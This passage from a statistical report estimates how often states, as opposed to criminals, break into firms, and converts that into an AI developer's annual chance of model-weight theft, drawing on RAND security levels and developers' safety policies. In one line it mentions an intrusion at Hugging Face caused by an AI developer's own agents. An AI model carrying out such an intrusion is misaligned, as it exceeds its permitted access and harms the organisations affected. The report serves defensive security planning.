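| 100% | 217 | 62% | 0.43 |

The bounds are 43 percentage points apart, which is the unattributed fraction of the list. A list ten times as long with the same fraction unattributed would have bounds just as wide.

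The last column matters most for a base rate. If the unattributed intrusions resemble the attributed ones, leaving them out gives the correct share, 33%, but the rate is still too low. The corrected rate of 0.13 from the earlier sections counts only attributed intrusions, so as a rate for all intrusions it is correct only if states carried out none of the other 150. The highest rate in the table is more than three times as large as 0.13, which is the lowest.

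It can be easier to think about how often analysts attribute state intrusions at all. If they attribute half of them, rightly or wrongly, the 67 represent 133 state intrusions, or 38% of the list. If they attribute 40%, the 67 represent 167, or 48%. The worst-case bounds correspond to attribution rates of 100% and 31%.

The bounds also depend on the estimate of 67, which is uncertain. The Lang-Reiczigel interval for the state share of attributed intrusions ran from 23% to 46%, or 46 to 92 intrusions. Combining the lower end with no state intrusions among the 150 unattributed ones, and the upper end with 150, widens the range to 13% to 69%.

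Bounds this wide can undermine a finding that looked solid. Safer-Lichtenstein, LaFree and Loughran (2017), in *Studying Terrorism Empirically*, applied them to a database of 1,473 political extremists in the United States. Among people whose employment status was known, 80% of those without work had committed or planned violence, compared with 56% of those with work. But employment status was missing for 61% of the extremists, and the bounds were 3% to 99% for people without work and 21% to 84% for people with it, so the data alone can't show which group was more violent. Membership of an extremist group was missing for only 1.5%, and the bounds were 59% to 61% for members and 66% to 75% for non-members. Non-members were therefore more violent whatever the missing values were.

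An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions one at a time, starting with the most believable. Suppose that 60 of the 150 unattributed intrusions involved a ransom demand and 90 did not. The MuddyWater case suggests that a state may sometimes pose as a ransomware gang, but states are unlikely to be behind more than one in five of the 60. Under that assumption, at most 12 + 90 = 102 of the 150 are state work, and the upper bound falls from 62% to 48%. Readers who reject the assumption can still use the 62% bound.

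### Multiple imputation

A planner may need a best estimate, which bounds do not give. Multiple imputation can provide one. In the procedure that Honaker and King (2010) describe, the researcher fills each gap in the dataset with a plausible value, repeats this to create several complete versions, analyses each one as usual and combines the results. Differences between the versions' results show how much the guesses matter.

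The guesses should use whatever the list records about each intrusion. Suppose that 120 of the 200 attributed intrusions involved a ransom demand, and that analysts labelled 12 of those 120 as state work, along with 48 of the other 80. With the usual error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true state share of 7% for intrusions with a ransom demand and 73% for those without. The next table applies these shares to the whole list. Each cell gives the number of intrusions and the probability that each is state work.

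| | Labelled state | Labelled criminal | Unattributed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ransom demand | 12 at 53% | 108 at 1% | 60 at 7% |
| No ransom demand | 48 at 98% | 32 at 37% | 90 at 73% |

The attributed intrusions also need imputed classes, because their labels may be wrong. The full procedure is:

1. Draw a sensitivity and a specificity at random from the range of values that fit the verified cases. Draw a labelled share for each row of the table in the same way.
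2. Use these to recalculate the probabilities in the table, replacing any negative share with zero.
3. Give every intrusion a class at random, as if tossing a coin weighted by its probability.
4. Calculate the state share of the completed list of 350.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, say 50 times, with new draws each time.
6. Average the 50 shares. To get the variance of this average, take the ordinary sampling variance of the share in one completed list, averaged over the 50, and add the variance between the 50 shares multiplied by 1 + 1/50.

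Skipping the draws in step 1 would make the interval too narrow, as the shortcut for the Rogan-Gladen estimate did.

On average, the procedure adds about 70 state intrusions (4 with a ransom demand and 66 without) to the 67, for a total of 137, or 39% of the list. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval is about 28% to 50%. The estimate is higher than 33% because intrusions without a ransom demand make up 60% of the unattributed cases but only 40% of the attributed ones.

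#### The assumption it adds

Multiple imputation assumes that the classes are "missing at random", which means that among intrusions that look alike in the recorded data, the chance of an attribution does not depend on who the attacker was. Here, the 90 unattributed intrusions without a ransom demand would have to contain the same share of state intrusions as the 80 attributed ones.

That could be wrong in either direction. Investigators may pursue a quiet break-in mainly when they suspect espionage, in which case more of the ones they ignored were the work of ordinary thieves. But the most skilled state teams may leave too little evidence for anyone to identify them. The calculation above also uses the same error rates for both rows, which is doubtful because a ransom demand is part of the disguise that leads analysts to miss a state's involvement.

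In *Solving the Problem of Unattributed Political Violence*, Bauer, Ruby and Pape (2015) address the same problem for attacks by militants. They recommend multiple imputation as the best available method, and say it gives unbiased results when researchers know why some attacks lack a named perpetrator and can control for those reasons with recorded variables. They consider these conditions reasonable because existing theory explains when militant groups claim their attacks. They report that imputation produced better results in their test case, the Pakistani Taliban's response to drone strikes.

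The argument depends heavily on the theory of claiming, because most attacks go unclaimed. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) reports that terrorist groups claim only a small portion of their attacks and that leaders generally deny their operatives were involved. Imputation can account for the reasons groups stay silent only if the dataset records them. According to FORRT's *Solving the Problem of Unattributed Political Violence*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, other researchers later reran the Taliban analysis with the original data and code and got a coefficient of −0.924 instead of −0.94. The rerun checks the calculation but doesn't test whether the Taliban carried out the attacks that the method assigned to them.

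For intrusions, only part of such a theory is available. Gangs name themselves because they want to be paid, but it is much less clear which recorded variables would explain why investigators name the culprit in one espionage case and not in another.

#### Testing the assumption

In *Methodological terrorism. For reals*, Gelman (2018) comments on the terrorism paper that used worst-case bounds. He prefers to impute and then check the assumptions, though he admits that he often ignores the problem in his own applied work. He also thinks that researchers turn to cruder methods, such as discarding every incomplete case, because imputation seems mysterious.

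As a simple check, suppose that an unattributed intrusion has twice the odds of being state work that an attributed one of the same kind has. For intrusions without a ransom demand, the odds rise from 2.75 to 5.5 and the probability from 73% to 85%. For intrusions with a demand, the probability rises from 7% to 12.5%. The state share of the whole list rises from 39% to 43%. Halving the odds lowers it to 35%. An analyst who thinks the odds could differ by a factor of two either way should report these figures next to the interval, because the interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

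Late attributions provide some evidence about which way to adjust. Suppose that 40 of the 200 attributions came more than a year after the intrusion became known. Until then, these 40 were unattributed too. If analysts eventually labelled 18 of them (45%) as state intrusions, the corrected share is 53%, against 33% for all the attributed intrusions. Applying 53% to the 150 unattributed intrusions gives a state share of 42% for the whole list. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, since analysts seldom return to old intrusions by unknown criminal groups. It is also imprecise, because it relies on only 40 cases.

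#### Filling in the details of space attacks

Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data*, filled a different kind of gap, missing details of how attackers had proceeded. They collected descriptions of 108 attacks on satellites, ground stations and their signals. All were incomplete, and on average they covered only two steps. The researchers worked out by hand which steps must have come before the reported ones and which techniques could have accomplished each. For a 1998 incident involving the ROSAT satellite, they added five steps with 2, 3, 4, 6 and 3 possible techniques, which multiply to 432 possible versions of the attack. Across all 108 attacks, there were 6,206 possible versions.

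They then recorded the highest and lowest level of sophistication among the versions of each attack, which resembles worst-case bounds for a single case. This is a sensible use of the versions, but counting all 6,206 as data would be a mistake. Attacks with many unknown details would supply more rows than well-documented ones, and ROSAT alone would supply 7%. Multiple imputation avoids this because each completed list contains every intrusion exactly once.

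ROSAT also shows a problem that filling in missing values can't fix, which is that the account of the incident itself may be wrong. Some sources say that an intrusion at a NASA centre made the satellite turn towards the sun, which damaged its sensor. A scientist from the project denies the connection. If he is right, all 432 versions describe an attack that never damaged the satellite.

Ear and colleagues did not impute the missing attackers. The original sources named an attacker, sometimes only by country, for 86 of the 108 attacks (80%, though the paper gives 76%). They note that 73% of the attacks were political, state espionage or criminal, and take this as a sign that states were probably behind space attacks. This is weak evidence because one of the three categories is crime. Anyone imputing classes from motives should keep the categories separate.

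### Correcting three classes with a matrix

So far, this report has classified every intrusion as either state or criminal. The working rule counted groups with a state's support as state, but some users will want to put them in a separate class, state-linked. The correction then requires estimates of how often analysts mistake each class for each of the others.

Take a separate invented list of 200 attributed intrusions. Each row of the table shows how analysts label intrusions of one true class.

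| True class | Labelled state | Labelled state-linked | Labelled criminal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| State-linked | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Criminal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose that 26% of the labels are state, 13% state-linked and 61% criminal. Write *s*, *k* and *c* for the true shares of state, state-linked and criminal intrusions. Each column of the table gives one equation:

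0.80*s* + 0.20*k* + 0.05*c* = 0.26

0.10*s* + 0.50*k* + 0.05*c* = 0.13

0.10*s* + 0.30*k* + 0.90*c* = 0.61.

The solution is 25% state, 15% state-linked and 60% criminal. A spreadsheet finds it by inverting the matrix of error rates, which gives a set of weights to apply to the labelled shares. For the state-linked class, the calculation is

*k* = −0.258 × 0.26 + 2.167 × 0.13 − 0.106 × 0.61 = 0.15.

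With two classes, the same procedure gives the Rogan-Gladen formula.

#### When the answer is unstable

Analysts in this example recognise only half of the state-linked intrusions. Suppose they actually recognise 30% and label 50% criminal, so that the middle row is 0.20, 0.30, 0.50. The same labels then lead to a very different result:

| Corrected share | Analysts recognise 50% of state-linked | Analysts recognise 30% of state-linked |
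|---|---:|---:|
| State | 25% | 22.5% |
| State-linked | 15% | 27.5% |
| Criminal | 60% | 50% |

The state-linked share almost doubles, although no labels have changed. Analysts could hardly distinguish these two cases with a realistic verified set. If they had correctly labelled 10 of 20 verified state-linked intrusions, the 95% interval for the rate of correct labelling would run from about 27% to 73%, which includes 30%.

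Chance variation in the labels also has a larger effect. If two of the 200 labels changed from criminal to state-linked, the corrected state-linked share would rise by 2.3 percentage points with the original row and by 4.2 with the altered one. In the two-class example, changing two labels from criminal to state moves the corrected share by 1.3 points.

This happens because the rows have become more alike. In the extreme case, the row for state-linked intrusions would be 0.425, 0.075, 0.50, the average of the other two rows. Ten state-linked intrusions would then produce the same labels, on average, as five state and five criminal ones. No formula could tell these two cases apart from the labels, and the matrix would have no inverse. This is equivalent to a Youden's index of zero, and coming close to it is just as dangerous.

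#### Merging classes or reporting a range

Merging classes helps if the decision doesn't depend on the difference between them. Someone who only needs to know what states do themselves can merge state-linked intrusions with criminal ones. The state share is then 25% or 22.5% depending on the row, a small difference. An AI developer, which needs the wider definition, would merge them with state intrusions instead. The combined share is then 40% under the original row and 50% under the altered one. Merging doesn't remove the uncertainty in this case, because the uncertainty is about which intrusions are state-linked and which are criminal.

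Merging can also bias the estimate, because the merged class's sensitivity depends on its mix of state and state-linked intrusions. With the original matrix, analysts label 90% of state intrusions and 70% of state-linked ones as either state or state-linked, which gives a sensitivity of 82.5% on this list. A verified set with three state cases for every state-linked one would give 85%, and the two-class formula would then put the merged share at 39%, when the true share is 40%. With the ratio reversed, the formula would give 45%. These errors are smaller than the difference between the two versions of the matrix, so merging is usually still the better choice when there are few verified cases.

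If users need the state-linked class separately, the analyst should repeat the correction for every set of error rates consistent with the verified cases and report the range of estimates. For the two sets tried here, that range is 15% to 27.5%. This may be too wide to be useful for planning, but reporting only 15% would be misleading.

The same method can handle "other", which the two-class calculation left out, as a third class. The matrix would then include mistakes like the one in the TV5Monde case, where people first blamed jihadists for a Russian operation. Using both extra classes would take four rows and twelve independent error rates, compared with six for three classes and two for the original pair. There are too few verified cases to estimate twelve rates, and intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, where an AI developer's own agents were responsible, are too new for anyone to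 estimate how often analysts mislabel them. For now it is better to count these newer intrusions separately and leave their count uncorrected.

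## From the corrected count to a developer's compromise probability

An AI developer planning its security for next year wants to know how likely a state is to get into its systems during that year. Dividing the number of state intrusions by the number of firm-years gives the rate, and the chance of at least one state intrusion in a year is then

probability = 1 − exp(−rate).

The formula comes from dividing the year into days. At a rate of 0.12 intrusions a year, the chance of an intrusion on any one day is 0.12 / 365, so the chance of none in 365 days is (1 − 0.12/365)³⁶⁵. That is almost exactly exp(−0.12), or 88.7%, which leaves an 11.3% chance of at least one intrusion. The calculation assumes that intrusions at a firm occur independently and at a steady rate.

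When the annual intrusion rate per firm is small, it nearly equals the probability that a firm is compromised that year. As the rate grows, it rises further above the probability, and can even exceed 1, because some firms suffer more than one intrusion in a year.

| Count used (invented example) | State intrusions | Rate | Annual probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw state labels | 60 | 0.120 | 11.3% |
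| Corrected for labelling errors | 67 | 0.133 | 12.5% |
| Also treating unattributed intrusions like attributed ones | 117 | 0.233 | 20.8% |

The last row is the central case from here on. Correcting the labels adds about one percentage point, and including the unattributed intrusions adds eight.

Multiplying the annual rate by the number of years extends the estimate to a longer period. Over three years, the central case gives a compromise probability of 1 − exp(−0.70), or 50%. A developer that expects a model to be worth stealing for three years should plan with that figure.

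### What the 20.8% measures

The 20.8% is the chance that a state gets into some system or account of an average firm on the list. To steal a trained model, the intruders must also find its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), get access to them and copy them without being stopped, though the files may run to terabytes.

If 5% of state intrusions reached the weights, the rate of theft in the central case would be 0.05 × 0.233 ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2% a year. The 5% is invented, and the true share depends far more on the developer's own defences than on anything in a list of other firms' intrusions.

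Some thefts would never appear on such a list because they involve no intrusion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, considers how attackers might steal the techniques behind a model instead of its weights. A researcher can give away such a technique in a short conversation at a conference, and a stranger can read one off a screen. The experts consulted for the study were most worried about human sources.

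An AI developer may also attract more attacks than the average technology firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes unreleased model weights as attractive targets for attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states. That is a good reason to expect a higher rate, but it doesn't show how much higher.

### Uneven targeting

Suppose that ten of the 100 invented firms suffer half of the 117 state intrusions. That is about 58 intrusions in 50 firm-years, or 1.17 per firm-year, which gives each of the ten a 69% chance of at least one intrusion a year. The other 90 firms suffer the same number in 450 firm-years, which gives each a 12% chance. The 20.8% implied by the average rate is therefore too low for the ten firms and too high for the other 90.

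A list can show whether states concentrate their intrusions on a few firms. If they spread them evenly, fewer than one of the 100 firms would be expected to suffer five or more intrusions over the five years. With ten heavily targeted firms, about seven would. Labelling errors and missing attributions make the pattern less clear, and investigators may look harder at some firms, but if the same few firms appear repeatedly, that is a reason not to use the average.

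To decide which group it resembles, the developer then needs to know what the heavily targeted firms have in common. If they are mostly defence contractors, a developer with military customers probably belongs with them. If they are makers of widely used software, the reason for attacking them may not apply to a company whose main asset is a model. The choice of group alone moves the probability from 12% to 69%, a wider range than any error in the labels is likely to produce.

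### Intrusions that nobody discovers

The list includes unattributed intrusions, but it omits those that nobody noticed and those that victims noticed but did not disclose. If only a fraction *d* of state intrusions are on the list, the true rate is the rate calculated from the list divided by *d*.

| Share of state intrusions that reach the list | Rate | Annual probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.23 | 21% |
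| 50% | 0.47 | 37% |
| 25% | 0.93 | 61% |
| 10% | 2.33 | 90% |

The unattributed intrusions could add at most 150 state cases, but there is no such limit on how many the undiscovered intrusions could add. Counting undiscovered intrusions would probably also raise the state share, since extortion gangs mostly identify themselves.

The best-known evidence that the count misses many state intrusions is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how common advanced attacks are.

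Outsiders can't check this testimony because the cases are secret, but the people giving it were in a position to know. It concerns the most advanced operations, so it doesn't show that the vast majority of all state intrusions stay hidden. RAND also writes that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, but it cites a study of undisclosed software flaws, which is only indirect evidence of how long intruders go undetected. Assuming that half of state intrusions are missing is therefore a fairly cautious guess.

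### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the central case and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption | Values tried | State intrusions | Annual probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Central case | | 117 | 20.8% |
| Specificity | 0.85 to 1.00 | 81 to 131 | 15% to 23% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 to 0.60 | 97 to 159 | 18% to 27% |
| Unattributed intrusions that are state work | none to all | 67 to 217 | 12.5% to 35% |
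| State intrusions never discovered | none to half | 117 to 233 | 21% to 37% |

The labelling errors matter, but less than the intrusions that have no label. Someone with a month to spend on this example should probably spend it on the 150 unattributed cases before trying to measure the analysts' sensitivity more precisely.

Changing one assumption at a time can mislead, because the effects of the assumptions combine. With specificity at 0.85 and sensitivity at 0.60, the two changes would cancel exactly and the probability would again be 20.8%. With specificity at 0.85 and sensitivity at 0.95, it would be 12%, lower than with either change alone. With specificity at 1.00 and sensitivity at 0.60, it would be 30%.

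Health researchers call this kind of exercise quantitative bias analysis, and *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* reviews software for it. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* applies the method to a test of a program that looks for strokes in head scans. The researchers had judged the program against radiologists' readings, which can also be wrong. They first recalculated the program's accuracy for every combination of three fixed values for the radiologists' sensitivity and three for their specificity. This includes combinations that changing one value at a time would miss, but it doesn't show which combinations are likely.

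### Monte Carlo bias analysis

For that, the BrainScan researchers went on to a Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws every uncertain input at random, calculates the result and repeats this many times. They used 50,000 rounds. For the invented list, each round could go like this:

1. Draw a sensitivity from Beta(33, 9) and a specificity from Beta(96, 6), the distributions that the verified cases gave earlier. Draw a labelled share from Beta(61, 141), which reflects 60 state labels among 200.
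2. Put the three values into the Rogan-Gladen formula. If the corrected share is below 0 or above 1, discard the round and count it as discarded.
3. Draw a factor between one half and two, with halving as likely as doubling. Multiply the odds that an attributed intrusion is state work by this factor to get the odds for an unattributed one, and calculate the number of state intrusions among the 150.
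4. Draw the fraction of state intrusions that nobody discovered, with every value from 0 to 50% equally likely. Divide the total so far by the fraction that somebody did discover.
5. Divide by 500 firm-years and convert the rate to a probability.

The estimate is the median result across all the rounds, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. By a rough calculation, the median is 27% and the interval runs from 16% to 42%. Without step 4, the median would be 21% and the interval would run from 14% to 28%. Step 4 raises the estimate because undiscovered intrusions can only add to the count.

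*Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's advice to undo errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose, and the correction here follows it. A state breaks in, somebody discovers the intrusion or doesn't, and somebody then attributes it or doesn't, rightly or wrongly. Labeling errors arise last, so the correction starts with them. Doubling the 60 state labels first, to allow for undiscovered cases, would double the false labels too. The formula would then give 143 state intrusions among the attributed cases and their undiscovered counterparts, whereas the right order gives 133.

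#### Choosing the distributions

An analyst without verified cases has to turn an expert's opinion into a distribution. *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, a Canadian study of cancer patients, gives a recipe for rates with a best estimate *x* and a 95% range from *L* to *U*:

*sd* = (*U* − *L*) / 3.92

*α* = *x* × (*x*(1 − *x*)/*sd*² − 1)

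*β* = (1 − *x*) × (*x*(1 − *x*)/*sd*² − 1).

If an expert puts the specificity at 0.95 and is 95% sure that it lies between 0.90 and 0.99, the corresponding distribution is about Beta(85, 4.5). The parameters add up to 89.5, so the expert's opinion counts as much as about 90 verified criminal cases. An expert who has seen only a dozen such cases should give a wider range.

Step 1 draws sensitivity and specificity separately, but the two are probably connected. Analysts who hesitate to blame a state will make fewer false accusations but miss more state intrusions. Both effects raise the corrected share, so allowing for the connection would widen the interval.

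#### Impossible draws

The BrainScan researchers discarded draws that produced negative counts and reported how many they kept, because the proportion kept indicates whether the assumed error rates fit the data. In the invented example, almost no draws produce a negative count, but roughly one in eight would if there were only 18 state labels among the 200. Discarding those draws removes the lowest specificities and so raises the estimate, which is a good reason to report how many were discarded.

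Unlike the usual 95% interval, this one (16% to 42%) mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions, because steps 3 and 4 use no data. Another analyst who let the undiscovered fraction go up to 80% would get a higher estimate from the same list, and neither could use the list to prove the other wrong.

### The tipping point

A developer may care only about whether the probability reaches some threshold. Suppose it has decided to pay for stronger defences if a state intrusion is at least 15% likely each year. The analyst can then work backwards from 15% to find how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision.

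A probability of 15% corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.85) = 0.163, which is about 81 state intrusions in 500 firm-years, or 23.2% of the 350. Writing *t* for this share and solving the Rogan-Gladen formula for specificity gives

specificity = (1 − labelled share − *t* × (1 − sensitivity)) / (1 − *t*) = (0.70 − 0.232 × 0.20) / 0.768 = 0.85.

The result falls below the threshold if analysts mislabel more than about 15% of criminal intrusions as state work. An error rate that high is unlikely if the verified cases are typical of the list. With a true specificity of 0.85, analysts would correctly label 95 or more of 100 verified criminal cases less than one time in 500.

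Sensitivity alone cannot change the decision, because even perfect sensitivity leaves the probability at 17%. The decision would change if fewer than about 15 of the 150 unattributed intrusions were state work. Two moderate errors together could also change it, since with a specificity of 0.90 the probability falls below the threshold if fewer than 24 of the 150 are state work.

Undiscovered intrusions, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the list is missing half of all state intrusions, specificity would have to be below 0.77 for the estimate to fall below 15%. In the Monte Carlo analysis, about one round in 20 ends below 15% assuming all intrusions were discovered, and about one in 100 does when step 4 is included.

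Medical researchers ask the same kind of question. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* compared people whose records mentioned severe stress with people whose records did not. The researchers calculated how much unrecorded stress in the second group it would take to hide a true increase in risk of 20%, 30% or 50%. Readers can then judge whether that much unrecorded stress is believable without accepting anyone's distribution for it.

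### When the labels affect the decision

Relabelling an intrusion moves it from one class of attacker to the other but doesn't change the total. The invented firms suffer 350 known intrusions in 500 firm-years, so each firm has a 50% chance of at least one a year, however accurate the labels are.

| Specificity | State intrusion | Criminal intrusion | Either |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 23% | 35% | 50% |
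| 0.95 | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 42% | 50% |

A developer deciding whether to install software updates faster can ignore the first two columns of probabilities, because prompt updates keep out both spies and thieves. The attribution labels matter when a defence is worth adopting only against one kind of attacker. For AI developers, the usual way to distinguish kinds of attacker comes from RAND.

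### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each one. A system at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop attacks up to OC3.

| Category | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
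| OC2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

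SL3 defends against criminal groups, and SL4 also defends against leading state groups. At SL3, RAND calls for measures such as fewer people with access to the weights, an insider-threat programme and constant penetration testing. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and special hardware for every external connection. A developer that expects only criminals has little reason to pay for these additions.

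However, the labels match the categories only loosely, because RAND defines the categories by an operation's resources and treats the attackers' identity only as an example. A state group that spends a week on a low-priority target may run an OC2 operation, which SL2 could stop. Clumsy intrusions are often the easiest to discover, so many of the state intrusions on a list may be of this kind, and the OC4 operations may be among those nobody found. The rate of state intrusions is therefore not the rate of OC4 attacks. To estimate the rate of OC4 attacks, an analyst would have to code each intrusion's sophistication.

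RAND also scored 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for each category, based on the experts' opinions. Each score represents roughly how likely a single operation using that method is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The scores leave out how often anyone tries, so they aren't base rates. RAND points out that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one.

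The two kinds of figure fit together in a simple way:

rate of successful intrusions = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The central rate of 0.233 could come from 2.3 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success each, or from about one attempt every two years with a 50% chance. A count of successes can't distinguish these cases, but a developer could still use the formula to adjust the rate for itself. If it draws three times as many attempts as the average firm and each is half as likely to succeed, its rate is 1.5 times 0.233, or 0.35, which gives a 30% chance of at least one compromise in a year.

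#### Successors

Work since 2024 has extended the security levels but has not added frequencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and chip suppliers, are working on a technical roadmap and a standard for that level.

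The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the attacker categories and adds a separate set of five levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques behind the models. They write that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. They describe the framework as a guide to what it would take to secure a given insight against a given attacker. They leave the developer to decide whether that protection is worth having, by weighing the insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost.

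### What AI developers have committed to

Anthropic's security commitments show why the distinction between states and criminals matters in practice. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for the model Claude Opus 4. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic judged ASL-3 security by whether it gave the model's weights strong protection against non-state attackers. In May 2025, the company also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard. In the invented example, such a standard would address the 37% chance of a criminal intrusion but leave most of the 21% chance of a state intrusion uncovered. Mislabelling intrusions would therefore shift estimated risk between the category the standard covers and the one it mostly doesn't.

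The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For the industry as a whole, it recommends stronger security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but it promises ambitious research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

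*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, that makes a similar distinction. The framework assigns RAND's security level 2 to models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. According to the framework, well-resourced states might want such a model, but the harm to innovation from higher security would probably outweigh the benefit. For models that automate AI research, it recommends level 4, provided that the whole field adopts it.

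OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) doesn't use attacker categories. It lists controls for the weights, such as encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs, and describes its approach as risk-based. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards become stricter when a model's capabilities reach the High or Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because of the breach of Hugging Face and signs that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training, which is more about what the models might do than about who might steal them.

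Other companies have promised less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework gives a probability that somebody will compromise the weights, and neither uses a base rate of past intrusions. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of some harms its models could cause, but the framework includes no such estimate for theft. Anthropic says security should match the "strongest plausible threat actors", which requires a judgement about probability but not a number.

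Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports would be a natural place to publish a probability of compromise. The February 2026 report has a section on weight security, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions an appendix on the subject in the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, that its models might act against human intentions in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low". Such terms are as hard to convert into probabilities as the ones intelligence analysts use.

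### Planning from capability and stakes

Developers have good reasons for leaving base rates out. Their policies mostly follow what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments, under which a developer adopts stricter safeguards, including against theft, once a model reaches a certain capability. On this view, a developer should ask what a thief could do with the model and which attackers could steal it, and then defend against those attackers, however often they have struck.

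One argument for this is that past intrusion rates are a poor guide to future ones. States choose targets by their value, and a model that can automate research or design weapons may be worth far more to them than anything on the list. A low rate of past intrusions may only mean that nobody had yet built anything worth an expensive operation.

The most dangerous attacks are also too rare for their rate to be estimated well from a count. If nobody had found a single OC5 operation in the 500 invented firm-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% a year at the usual 95% confidence, even assuming that any such operation would have been noticed. The average over 100 firms is also a poor estimate of the risk to an AI developer that is a top target of a state capable of OC5 operations.

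Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may eventually need level 4 or 5 to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supply chains, because these can take years. A developer that waits until intrusions show up in the statistics will start too late, and nobody can take back stolen weights.

These are strong arguments against using a base rate alone. But knowing that a state could steal a model doesn't tell a developer how much to spend on preventing it. The most capable states could probably break into almost any company, and few companies build isolated facilities or restrict their researchers' travel. Someone has to decide which attackers are likely enough to plan for. Google DeepMind apparently chose level 2 for a model that states might want, which involves such a decision. So does the suggestion that a developer could protect its weights better than its insights.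 These decisions assume some probability of attack, and that assumption is harder to check when the probability isn't stated.

A developer can decide whether to move from SL3 to SL4 without a precise probability of compromise, but only if the stakes are large enough. Suppose that the move costs $200 million a year and prevents two thirds of the thefts that would otherwise happen, and that 5% of state intrusions reach the weights. The next table gives the smallest loss from a theft that would justify the cost. All its figures are invented.

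| Starting point | Annual probability of theft at SL3 | At SL4 | Loss that justifies the cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One of the ten heavily targeted firms | 5.7% | 1.9% | $5 billion |
| Central case | 1.2% | 0.4% | $26 billion |
| Central case, but specificity 0.85 | 0.8% | 0.3% | $37 billion |

If the developer thinks a theft would cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars, it should pay in every row, whatever the base rate or the labels. If it puts the loss at $2 billion, it shouldn't pay in any row. Between about $5 billion and $37 billion, the answer depends on the rate. The width of that range is due mostly to whether the developer is a favoured target, and less to how often analysts mistake criminals for a state.
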